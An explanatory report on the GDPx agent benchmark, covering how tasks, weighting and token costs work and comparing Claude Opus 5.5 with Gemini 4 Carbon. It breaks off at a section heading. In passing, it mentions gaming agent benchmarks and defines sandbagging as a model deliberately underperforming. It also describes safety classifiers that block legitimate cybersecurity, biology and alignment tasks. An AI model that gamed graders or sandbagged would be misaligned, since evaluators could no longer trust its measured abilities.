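# Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on the GDPx benchmark: performance and cost per task

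## Agent benchmarks, token prices and the two models before November 2026

The research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on November 1, 2026, to test AI agents on hard professional tasks in fields such as chip design and law. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the first leaderboard with a score of 12.0%, at an average cost of about $51 per task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 10.9%, at an average of about $16 per task.

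Gemini 4 Carbon achieved about nine-tenths of Claude Opus 5.5's score for less than a third of the cost. The difference in cost is more surprising than the difference in score, because the two companies charged the same standard token prices in October 2026. It depends on what an agent does during a task and how the charges add up as it works.

### Tasks, grading and harness

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, April 2026) divides a benchmark into the tasks, the method of evaluation, and the harness, which is the set of tools, instructions and interfaces that the testers give the model. Older benchmarks needed almost no harness. MMLU, which academic researchers released in 2020, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. A short program turns each question into a prompt and checks the letter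 the model gives as its answer. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, which left little room for the benchmark to measure further progress.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, files or a browser. At each step, the model reads the task and the whole record of its work so far, then chooses an action, such as opening a spreadsheet or running a script. A program called the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. An attempt is one complete run of one model on one task.

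Agent benchmarks are harder to grade than multiple-choice tests because an agent hands in a piece of work. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, uses software tests to grade that work. It draws on about 93,000 accepted code changes in 12 open-source Python projects. Roughly 11,000 of them resolved a reported problem and came with new tests, and the benchmark uses the 2,294 of those in which at least one new test failed on the old code. The model receives the problem report and the old code, and passes if the tests pass after its changes. Few professions have such a convenient check, so a benchmark that covers law or materials science needs another way to grade.

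The harness can affect an agent's performance as much as the model does. In April 2026 Anthropic published a post-mortem on three bugs that had affected nearly all users of Claude Code, its coding agent, for weeks at a time. Many of those users had already concluded that Anthropic was degrading the model on purpose, according to Kan and colleagues. An agent's score therefore measures a model in a particular harness, and the same model can score higher or lower in another.

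Faulty tasks are a further problem. Kan and colleagues cite one estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and another that 30% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from 2025, have answers that conflict with the published literature. Such errors lower the highest possible score. They matter more on a test where the best model gets 12%, because a broken task looks just like a hard one.

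### How an agent runs up a bill

Companies and testers usually reach these models through an API, an interface through which a program sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. The provider charges by the token, the unit of text in which models read, write and are billed. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper at about 125,000. Prices come per million tokens, and three of them make up most of an agent's bill:

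- the input price, for text that the model reads for the first time;
- the output price, for everything it writes, including reasoning that the customer may never see;
- the cached price, a steeply discounted rate for text that the model has already read in the same task.

The cached price exists because a model has no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the whole record at every step, from the original instructions to the latest tool result. The provider can store its processed form of the older text and reuse it, which costs far less than processing the text again. For Opus 5.5, a cached token costs one-twentieth as much as a new input token.

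The cost of an attempt is the sum, over all its steps, of three products:

*attempt cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price)*

This example uses invented token counts and the real prices of Opus 5.5, which are $4 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. An agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step it writes 1,000 tokens and gets back 3,000 tokens of tool results, so the record grows by 4,000 tokens per step.

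| Invented example | 50 steps | Cost | 100 steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 216,000 | $0.86 | 416,000 | $1.66 |
| Cached tokens | 5,684,000 | $1.14 | 21,384,000 | $4.28 |
| Output tokens | 50,000 | $1.00 | 100,000 | $2.00 |
| Attempt cost | | $3.00 | | $7.94 |

Doubling the number of steps multiplies the cost by more than 2.5. Input and output tokens roughly double, but cached tokens nearly quadruple because each later step re-reads a longer record. Cached tokens account for more than half the cost of the longer attempt, although their price per token is by far the lowest of the three. This is consistent with Anthropic's remark, reported in *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026), that cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work. Without caching, the 50-step attempt would cost $24.60.

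Real bills include charges and discounts that the formula leaves out. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. The five-minute rate would add about 22 cents to the 50-step attempt. Stored text can also expire. If the agent in the example waited too long for a simulation to finish before its fiftieth step, re-reading 212,000 tokens would cost about 85 cents, instead of 4 cents from the cache. Anthropic also adds 10% to the whole bill for processing inside the United States, doubles the price of Opus 5.5 in a fast mode, and halves it for batches of work that can wait.

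### Why a cheaper token can make a dearer task

If a rival model charges half as much for every kind of token but needs 100 steps where the first model needs 50, its attempt costs $3.97, compared with $3.00 for the first model. The cost of an attempt depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as their prices, and a buyer can learn how many it uses only by running it.

Even the amount of text in a token varies between models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it changed the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and acknowledged that token use could rise by up to 35%. Kan and colleagues called this an implicit price increase of the same size. So even at equal token prices, a dollar may cover different amounts of text with Claude and Gemini. Conversely, Anthropic's larger Mythos model cost five times as much per token as Opus that spring, but Kan and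 colleagues reported that much of the difference disappeared in use because Mythos solved the same problems with fewer tokens.

Customers can partly control the number of tokens by setting the reasoning effort, which determines how many tokens a model uses to think before it answers. Higher effort generally improves answers but uses more tokens and takes longer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a choice of effort levels. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) connected this feature with business customers' growing worry about expensive AI bills.

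The effort setting can change whether Opus 5.5 costs less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. Its tokens are cheaper and its bills are lower at default settings, but it costs more at maximum effort, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Digital Matters is a small technology blog, and its claim would carry little weight alone, but Anthropic's own advice to developers is consistent with it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* warns that the new model tends to think more per turn than the old one at a given effort level, especially at the two highest levels, and tells customers who keep their old setting to expect more output tokens.

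### How cost came to stand beside the score

For some time, agent developers mostly reported accuracy but not cost. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton criticized this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They tested other researchers' agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with very simple strategies, such as calling the same model again whenever its answer failed the example tests. The simple strategies matched or outperformed the more elaborate agents and cost less. Among agents with similar accuracy, costs differed by almost a factor of a hundred.

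Kapoor and colleagues explained that a model's answers vary from one call to the next, so making more calls can raise the score. A leaderboard that ranks agents only by accuracy therefore favors whoever spends the most. They proposed plotting accuracy against cost to find the cost-performance frontier, or Pareto frontier, which consists of the agents that no other agent beats on both. They also wanted token counts published with the dollar figures so that readers could recalculate the cost when prices changed. This is useful for a model like Carbon, whose price doubled a month after GDPx appeared.

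Largely the same group put the idea into practice in 2025 with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran nine models on nine benchmarks under a common harness. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons, contrary to the usual expectation. The finding may not hold for later models, but it is a reason to measure the effect of extra effort instead of assuming that it helps.

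By 2026 the practice had spread to commercial testers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from all the main developers, shows an average cost per task beside each model's score on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* listed a cost of $5.98 per task for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. By the end of October, after the company had revised the index and replaced some of the tests, the cost was $10.04. Anthropic had not changed its prices in between, but the tasks and the amount of work they required had changed. A cost per task is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' costs on the same benchmark, and the difference between $51 on GDPx and $10 on the Intelligence Index does not mean that Opus 5.5 had become five times as expensive.

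Model developers had meanwhile begun to advertise how much useful work their models did per dollar. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, described them as increasingly competing on this measure rather than on benchmark scores alone.

### SemiAnalysis and the quarrel with GDPval

In their April article for SemiAnalysis, published before the firm had its own benchmark, Kan and colleagues argued that cost per task, not cost per token, determines what a provider can charge for a model. They expected token efficiency to become a major talking point of the year.

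SemiAnalysis studies the chip and AI industries and sells its research by subscription. One of its products, the Tokenomics model, covers the economics of AI models and has a dashboard that tracks developers' prices, release dates, performance claims and usage figures. The firm also employs engineers who use coding agents all day. Nearly all of them used only Claude for coding until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and in its article that month the firm joked about its reputation for "shilling Claude". A Claude model leads the firm's leaderboard, but this history is weak evidence of bias in the scores. In the same article, SemiAnalysis judged GPT-5.5 materially better than every other model at some tasks, having tested it early in a program run by OpenAI, and most of its engineers had by then started to switch between GPT-5.5 and Claude.

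The April article also criticized benchmarks in general, because developers choose which results to publish and train toward the tests that get attention. According to Kan and colleagues, Google had a nine-figure budget in 2025 for science and mathematics questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam. They concluded that benchmarks are bad but that everyone will keep using them. Just over six months later, the firm released its own benchmark, intended to replace GDPval.

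OpenAI released GDPval on September 25, 2025, to measure how well models do economically valuable work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. These occupations consist largely of knowledge work and account for a large share of wages. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

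GDPval was still widely used a year later. In *GDPx*, the post that launched the new benchmark, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call GDPval and its derivatives the most popular general-purpose benchmark on major release cards, citing the announcements of Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6, among others. Anthropic reported Opus 5.5's result on GDPval-AA v2.1, a version that Artificial Analysis maintains and that was part of its Intelligence Index in September 2026.

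Kan and colleagues first object to OpenAI's choice of tasks by share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models bring large returns, not from the economy at large. GDPx therefore deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance, a choice that depends on the revenue forecast. A benchmark weighted by GDP can give an idea of how much ordinary office work a model could take on. GDPx is instead designed to examine more closely the fields where SemiAnalysis expects the money to be.

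They also object that GDPval dates from a time when agents were, as they put it, not really a thing yet, and that its tasks suit a model that produces a document in one go. This somewhat overstates the history, since Claude Code was already on the market in the first half of 2025 and SWE-bench had been used to test models on real repositories since 2023. Their point about task design is sounder. A task that a model can finish in one sitting is a weak test of whether it can keep work on course for hundreds of steps, and it costs too little for differences in token use to show.

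### The two models in October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents it as the first model of a new family, equal on most work to Claude Fable 5.1, a more expensive model released a few weeks earlier, and 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Part of that saving comes from lower prices and the rest from using fewer tokens. Franzen reports that prices per million tokens fell by 20% for input (from $5 to $4) and output (from $25 to $20), and by 60% for cached input (from $0.50 to $0.20). If every price had fallen by 20%, a total saving of 40% would have required 25% fewer tokens per task. An agent that re-reads a long record needs a smaller reduction because the price of cached input fell much further.

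Opus 5.5 has low, medium, high, xhigh and max effort levels. Its default is medium, one level below Opus 5's, and customers cannot switch its thinking off. Anthropic warns that the same level does not mean the same amount of thinking in different models. In its own tests, Opus 5.5 at medium matched or beat Opus 5 at high on coding and knowledge work. Since the levels differ even between two Anthropic models, there is no reason to expect "high" to mean a similar amount of work in Google's and Anthropic's models.

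Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026, five weeks after Opus 5.5 and four days before GDPx. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced it as Google's strongest model and emphasized cybersecurity and long tasks. According to Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it at first, through a closed program named Fairwind, and it opened to paying developers on November 10. Most readers of the first GDPx leaderboard therefore could not yet try Carbon on their own work.

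Carbon had the same standard prices as Opus 5.5, at $4 for input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cached input. Google launched it at a 50% discount with no confirmed end date, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The discount expired at the end of November. The last column below applies each price list to the invented 50-step attempt above.

| | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Invented 50-step attempt |
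|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $3.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, standard price | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $3.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, introductory price | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $1.50 |

Artificial Analysis had early access and published the first broad comparison on the day of the announcement. Carbon ranked first on its Intelligence Index with 59 points, while Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on its separate index for coding agents, 62 to 59. The two models were already close before SemiAnalysis published anything.

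Carbon cost $7.76 per task and Opus 5.5 cost $10.04. Artificial Analysis used standard prices throughout, so price differences don't explain the gap. Carbon generated 123,000 output tokens per task and Opus 5.5 generated 173,000, which at $20 per million tokens comes to $2.46 and $3.46. If the averages weight tasks the same way, output accounts for about $1.00 of the $2.28 difference, and most of the rest must come from input tokens, new or cached. Opus 5.5 ran at max effort and Carbon at high, so part of the gap may reflect the testers' choice of settings rather than the models themselves.

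At standard prices, Opus 5.5 cost about 1.3 times as much per task as Carbon. At the introductory price, the same Carbon tokens would have cost $3.88, and the ratio would have been 2.6.

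## How GDPx was built and how it turns attempts into a score

Version 1.0 of GDPx contains 206 tasks in 11 domains. SemiAnalysis made them with 14 data partners, companies that specialize in particular fields. It wanted outside help because the best models now work close to the limits of human knowledge. According to Kan and colleagues, only an expert in the field can write a task that such a model usually fails and make sure that it fails for a good reason.

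On the benchmark's website, Kan and colleagues list three partners for chip design, two for materials science and one for each of the other domains. The last column below is calculated from the weighting rules, which give every domain an equal share of the score and split that share equally among its partners.

| Domain | Data partners | Each partner's share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex | 3.0% |
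| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated | 4.5% |
| Cybersecurity | Arithmetic | 9.1% |
| Biology | LatchBio | 9.1% |
| Finance | Living Context | 9.1% |
| Legal | Chakra | 9.1% |
| Quant trading | Third Moment | 9.1% |
| Recursive self-improvement | Extrapolate | 9.1% |
| Hardware design | Beautiful Machines | 9.1% |
| Alignment | Fleet | 9.1% |
| Software engineering | Datacurve | 9.1% |

Quant trading is trading based on statistical models. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of improving AI systems. Alignment is research on getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend.

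LatchBio's benchmarks give some idea of what a biology task might involve. In November 2026 LatchBio published a set of 49 problems that ask agents to make decisions about public proteomics data (large-scale measurements of proteins). It ran 38 combinations of model and settings, and the best passed 49.7% of its runs. *Verifiable Environments for AI in Biology* (Workman, 2026), a conference talk by LatchBio's co-founder, describes another benchmark built on spatial biology, along with a longer version that requires a realistic investigation in many steps. The GDPx tasks may look quite different, and if they meet SemiAnalysis's target for difficulty, they must also be much harder than the proteomics problems.

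### Choosing domains by expected revenue

SemiAnalysis chose domains where it expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue, and left out government, real estate and insurance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026), a follow-up from November 26, argues that many tasks already can't justify the cost of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's expensive new model, and expects even fewer to justify the cost of its successors. If that is right, the strongest models will be used mostly for work where a slightly better answer is worth a lot of money, and a test of them should consist of that kind of work.

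This is a forecast that nobody can check yet. Some evidence suggests that spending has moved toward demanding uses. *AgentX*, another SemiAnalysis article (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), reports that business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. But that figure doesn't show which industries the money came from. Each insurance claim may be worth little to an AI company, but insurers handle a great many of them, and revenue depends on volume as well as price. Prices also change, as they did when Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5, so a frontier model that is too expensive for a job this year may be worth using for it next year.

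The main alternative is to start from an existing list of occupations or industries. GDPval starts from the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark from a laboratory at Berkeley, uses O*NET, the US government's classification of occupations. According to the technology site Noqta, the benchmark has 1,490 task instances in 55 occupational subfields, including engineering, healthcare and animation.

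An outside list makes it harder for testers to favor, even by accident, the fields they know best or the ones where a model they like does well. It also ties the average score to work that many people do. The drawback is that leading models already do much ordinary office work well, and tasks that every model passes don't help rank them. Kan and colleagues go further and call the choice of domains in both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam a mistake, which is too strong unless a benchmark's only purpose is to rank the most capable models.

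The selection also leans toward technology, SemiAnalysis's own industry. Chip design, cybersecurity, recursive self-improvement, alignment and software engineering are all mostly the work of technology companies, and together they make up 45% of the score. Expected revenue, which SemiAnalysis used to choose the domains, might well justify favoring these fields. But SemiAnalysis weighted the domains equally, and expected revenue seems less likely to justify giving alignment the same weight as software engineering, which already has a large market.

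### From an attempt to a score

Each attempt receives a grade between 0 and 1. In some domains the grade is binary, so an agent gets 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. In others it is continuous, so an agent gets credit for the parts it got right. Legal and finance use binary grades by default.

By default GDPx averages the grades of three attempts at each task, which comes to 618 attempts for a model that runs the whole benchmark. It then averages the task grades for each partner, the partner grades for each domain, and finally the grades of the 11 domains:

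*GDPx score = 100 × (1/11) Σ domains (1/P) Σ partners (1/N) Σ tasks (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)/3*

Here *P* is the number of partners in a domain, *N* is the number of tasks from one partner, and *g₁*, *g₂* and *g₃* are the grades of the three attempts. The formula treats all tasks from the same partner alike.

Tasks from different partners can count for different amounts. If each of the 14 partners had supplied an equal share of the 206 tasks, or about 15 each, finishing one cybersecurity task on all three attempts would add 0.62 points to a model's score, and doing the same on one chip design task would add 0.21.

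A smaller, invented benchmark shows how this affects a comparison. Domain X has three partners and domain Y has one. Each partner supplies 10 tasks, for a total of 40, and each model gets the same score on all three attempts at a given task.

| Invented model | Result | Grade in X | Grade in Y | Tasks finished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finishes 4 tasks from one partner in X | 13.3% | 0% | 10% | 6.7 |
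| B | Finishes 4 tasks in Y | 0% | 40% | 10% | 20.0 |
| C | Finishes nothing, but gets a quarter of the credit on every task in Y | 0% | 25% | 0% | 12.5 |

Models A and B each finish four tasks, but B scores three times as high because its tasks come from a domain with a single partner. Model C scores higher than A even though it finishes no tasks.

Averaging the attempts also hides how consistent a model is. Under binary grading, a model that always finishes the same 12 tasks out of 100 gets the same average as one that finishes 36 tasks, but each only once in three tries. A customer who can easily check the results might prefer the second model and rerun it when it fails, but the first would be better for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

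The top score of 12% is a weighted average grade, so it is loose to call it a task completion rate, as some of the coverage did. Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and the site published without a human reading it first, reported that no model exceeded a 12% success rate and that even the best models fail in the great majority of cases. The second claim is probably true. If a finished task always earns full credit, the completion rate, weighted in the same way as the score, can be at most 12%, and partial credit would make it lower. The unweighted share of completed tasks could still be higher or lower than 12%, depending on which partners' tasks were finished.

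On long tasks, a model can score far higher when testers give partial credit than when they count only fully completed tasks. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026, places agents in a simulated software company with 26 simulated colleagues, who sometimes give conflicting requirements. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change fixes the problem, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Artificial Analysis found a similar gap with AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office projects that require an agent to search emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but met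 all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

GDPx mixes the two kinds of grade in one average. At launch, nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and legal, so two of the 11 domains barely separated the models. Opus 5.5 had to average about 14.7% in the other nine to score 12.0% overall. In their November follow-up, Kan and colleagues also published an alternative leaderboard that uses partial grades for finance and legal to get more information from those domains. This gives some credit for a nearly correct contract, which a law firm might reasonably think deserves none.

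### Selecting tasks for difficulty

SemiAnalysis wanted GDPx to be hard enough to stay useful as models improve. Kan and colleagues describe making finance or cybersecurity tasks that models like GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 solve less than 20% of the time. Many new benchmarks start with a best score above 50%, which leaves less room to measure later models.

Selecting tasks for difficulty also tends to select broken ones, because a model can't solve a task whose answer key is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are faulty and that 190 of the 950 sound ones are hard enough to keep. Keeping every task that models fail would select all 240, and the share of faulty tasks would rise from 5% of the candidates to 21% of the benchmark.

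Kan and colleagues accuse many popular benchmarks of using unfair tasks, and they rely on their partners' expertise to avoid doing the same. Workman described a review of this kind at LatchBio, where experts found ambiguous instructions and badly chosen passing thresholds in the company's spatial biology tasks. The review was useful, but it also shows that specialists make such mistakes. The zeros from almost every model in finance and legal could come from similar mistakes as well as from very hard tasks.

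Removing the tasks that one model solves can also be unfair to that model. Two equally good models might each solve 30 of 100 candidate tasks, with 20 of those tasks in common. If the testers remove every task the first model solved, 70 remain. The first model then scores zero, apart from any lucky successes when it tries again, while the second solves 10 of the 70 and scores 14%.

It isn't clear that SemiAnalysis did anything like this. The 20% figure is an aim, and experts can pursue it by writing harder tasks without discarding the ones a certain model solves. If SemiAnalysis did screen tasks against GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the screening would have put those two at a disadvantage to Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced only four days before the launch. If anything, the scores would then understate Opus 5.5's lead.

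Opus 5.5 was less than six weeks old when GDPx appeared, so the partners may have tried out many tasks on older models. That could still have affected Opus 5.5's score. Kan and colleagues observe that models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses across the domains, so tasks that an older Claude model failed may be harder than average for a newer one. The size of any such effect depends on which models the partners used and how many tasks they rejected, and estimating it would require SemiAnalysis to publish both.

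### Partners that also sell to AI companies

Kan and colleagues credit the recent improvement in specialized benchmarks largely to startups that build environments for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries a task, receives a grade and adjusts. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks and a grader that compares the model's result with a reference solution. Benchmarks need much the same parts. The research institute Epoch AI notes that developers can use an environment and its tasks for training or benchmarking, and that training is more common.

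At least two of the 14 partners sell to companies whose models GDPx might test. Fleet, which made the alignment tasks that determine 9% of the GDPx score, says in a job advertisement that it works with frontier labs and builds evaluations and environments. Sacra's *Fleet*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Fleet's annualized revenue grew from $1 million in 2025 to $60 million in April 2026 as AI labs bought more training environments. The $60 million is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four, so Fleet took in about $15 million over three months.

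Datacurve, the software engineering partner, is in a similar position. In *Datacurve*, its founders, Ge and Lee, advertise expert data that AI labs can use to improve their models at debugging and other coding work. AI Engineer's *Datacurve*, a profile from a conference organizer, lists training environments and benchmarks among the company's products. Employees of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the company's $15 million funding round in October 2025, according to Sacra's *Datacurve*. The company's customers matter more than these investments, which seem a minor concern because they came from individual employees of rival labs.

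If a lab had trained a model on environments from the company that wrote a domain's tasks, the model would have practiced on similar problems, perhaps with similar graders, while its rivals had not. A 10-point advantage in one domain with a single partner would raise the overall score by 0.9 points. That advantage could come partly from skill that would carry over to a customer's work and partly from familiarity with how one company sets problems.

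There is no evidence that Anthropic or Google bought the GDPx tasks themselves. The low scores make it unlikely, at least on a large scale, because a model trained on the actual tasks should score much higher than 12%. The scores don't rule out training on related material. Neither Fleet nor Datacurve names its lab customers in its public descriptions, and it is unclear whether most of the other partners sell training environments. SemiAnalysis could settle much of this by asking each partner to disclose which labs it supplies and whether it has sold them anything similar to its GDPx tasks.

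### What SemiAnalysis has made public

The benchmark's website gives the overall scores, the results by domain, and the average cost and output tokens per task. It also names the partners and has a section for rollouts, which are records of individual attempts. SemiAnalysis reserves part of the launch post for paying subscribers. Its free material leaves out much of what another tester would need to repeat the measurements:

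- The agent software. Readers don't know whether every model used the same harness or each ran in its own developer's product, such as Claude Code.
- The reasoning effort. Without the settings, it is impossible to say how much of a difference in cost comes from the models.
- Limits on time or tokens. An agent that works slowly but well may run out of either before it can submit anything. A tight limit would lower its score, and could also make it look cheaper.
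- The graders. A grader can be a program that compares numbers, or another language model that reads a report and applies a list of criteria. A program is more consistent but may reject a good answer in an unexpected form, and a model may favor a certain style of writing.
- The full set of tasks, with the number from each partner. Without those numbers nobody outside can calculate how much a single task contributes to the score.

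Secrecy about the tasks protects the benchmark. Once a task and its solution are on the internet, they can end up in the next model's training data, and the benchmark then measures memorization. SemiAnalysis does not keep all its benchmarks secret. In August 2026, Quilici and colleagues released AgentX, a benchmark of how well different chips run coding agents, as open source, along with a dataset that they valued at $3 million. Openness does little harm to a speed test like AgentX because a chip can't be trained on the answers.

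Hidden graders are harder to defend because graders can fail in ways their makers don't notice. Noqta reports that the Berkeley lab behind Agents' Last Exam had shown two months earlier that it could game eight of the most popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench. The lab published about 10% of its own benchmark's tasks and kept more than 1,000 private, with some rotation over time. A similar sample from GDPx would be only about 20 tasks, roughly two per domain. That would be enough for a chip designer or a lawyer to judge whether the tasks resemble real work and are graded sensibly, and the other 90% would stay private.

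## The first leaderboard, with Opus 5.5 at 12.0% and Carbon at 10.9%

SemiAnalysis launched GDPx with results for 20 models. The eight highest scores went to models from four companies:

| Rank | Model | Developer | GDPx score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12.0% |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 9.0% |
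| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 8.5% |
| 6 | GPT 6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 8.4% |
| 7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 8.2% |
| 8 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 7.3% |

Some well-known models were far behind. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored 5.4%, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, scored 3.9%.

Opus 5.5 scored a surprising 3.5 points higher than Fable 5.1 on GDPx, about three times its lead over Carbon. Anthropic had presented the two Claude models as equal on most work. The gap may reflect a real difference between them. But if they are about equal, filters or chance can produce a gap of several points on this benchmark, and the 1.1-point lead over Carbon would be very weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is better.

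### Results by domain

The overall scores hide large differences between fields. Kan and colleagues name the best model in most of the domains:

| Domain | Best model at launch |
|---|---|
| Chip design, hardware design, quant trading | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Biology, software engineering | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Recursive self-improvement, materials science | GPT-6 Astra |
| Cybersecurity | Muse Wonder Full |
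| Finance, legal | None (nearly every model scored zero) |

The summary names no winner for alignment. SemiAnalysis shows the domain results in charts, and its text describes the margins without giving figures. For example, it says Carbon "edges out" the win in software engineering and GPT-6 Astra wins "convincingly" in recursive self-improvement. The axis of the domain chart on the benchmark's website runs to 40%, so some models apparently do several times better in their strongest domain than overall.

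Carbon also beat Opus 5.5 in cybersecurity, where both Gemini models placed behind Meta's Muse models but ahead of everything from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TecStudio's *Gemini 4 Carbon perde por pouco para Claude em benchmark* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the launch. Counting cybersecurity, each model beat the other in three domains. Opus 5.5 has the higher total either because its three leads were larger or because it also did better in alignment, materials science or recursive self-improvement.

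Carbon's win in software engineering doesn't fit well with other tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Opus 5.5 leads Carbon 58 to 55 on the index for coding agents, the same three-point lead it had in October. On FrontierCode v1.1, one of the tests in the October index, Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5.5 56% and Carbon 51%. The models ran in different harnesses, Claude Code for Opus 5.5 and Google's Antigravity for Carbon, which may explain part of the difference. Still, GDPx has only about 19 software engineering tasks if its domains are similar in size, and a narrow win on so few tasks is weak evidence against a larger set of coding tests.

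Kan and colleagues think Carbon probably won the biology domain because its safety classifiers are weaker, not because it knows more biology. Real scientific ability could also explain the win. In October, Carbon had the best result on four of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, including Terminal-Bench-Science, and Artificial Analysis attributed its first place partly to its performance on scientific tasks. But GPT-6 Astra won materials science, where filters rarely interfere, which slightly favors the explanation from Kan and colleagues.

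The models' ranking also depends on the kind of work. Carbon beat Muse Wonder by 4.1 points and Grok 4.7 by 7.0 on GDPx. But on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's set of office projects, Carbon was rated 1609, below Muse Wonder (1659) and Grok 4.7 (1638). A company that mainly wants help with email, spreadsheets and presentations would learn little from Carbon's second place on GDPx.

### How safety classifiers lower a score

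A safety classifier is a filter that runs beside the model and blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. It has only the text to work from, and a request to find a flaw in a server looks much the same whether it comes from the server's owner or a criminal. Anthropic has chosen to be cautious. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that Opus 5.5 and its other generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work".

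Long tasks make the problem worse because the filter has more chances to intervene. Suppose it wrongly blocks 1% of the steps in a legitimate task and one block ends the attempt. If the errors were independent, only 37% of 100-step attempts would finish. The errors probably cluster in certain tasks, so more than 37% would finish, but a filter that seems accurate on single questions can still stop a large share of an agent's work.

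A blocked attempt usually scores zero. If a model would score 20% in a domain and a filter blocks half of its attempts at random, it scores 10% instead. The drop in that one domain lowers its overall score by 0.9 points, which is most of the 1.1-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Carbon.

Kan and colleagues report that classifiers sometimes intervene in three of the 11 domains: cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Alignment work can trigger them because researchers often have to make a model misbehave before they can study how it does so, and their instructions can look like an attack. The classifiers might also affect other domains slightly. Anthropic acknowledges false positives in secure coding, which could come up in software engineering tasks.

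According to Kan and colleagues, the classifiers leave models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with "sandbagged" overall scores. Here the word means only that a filter lowered the score, whereas in AI safety research it usually means that a model deliberately performs below its ability.

It is harder to tell whether Carbon's own filters affected its score. Google gave selected cybersecurity defenders a version with fewer guardrails, and Franzen reports that they could still use it after the public release. SemiAnalysis tested Carbon before that release and lists it only as "Gemini 4 Carbon". If SemiAnalysis used the defenders' version, ordinary customers should expect worse results in cybersecurity than the leaderboard implies. Carbon was still listed at 10.9% in late November, when anyone could pay to use it, but SemiAnalysis may not have retested it.

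### The ranking without the three domains

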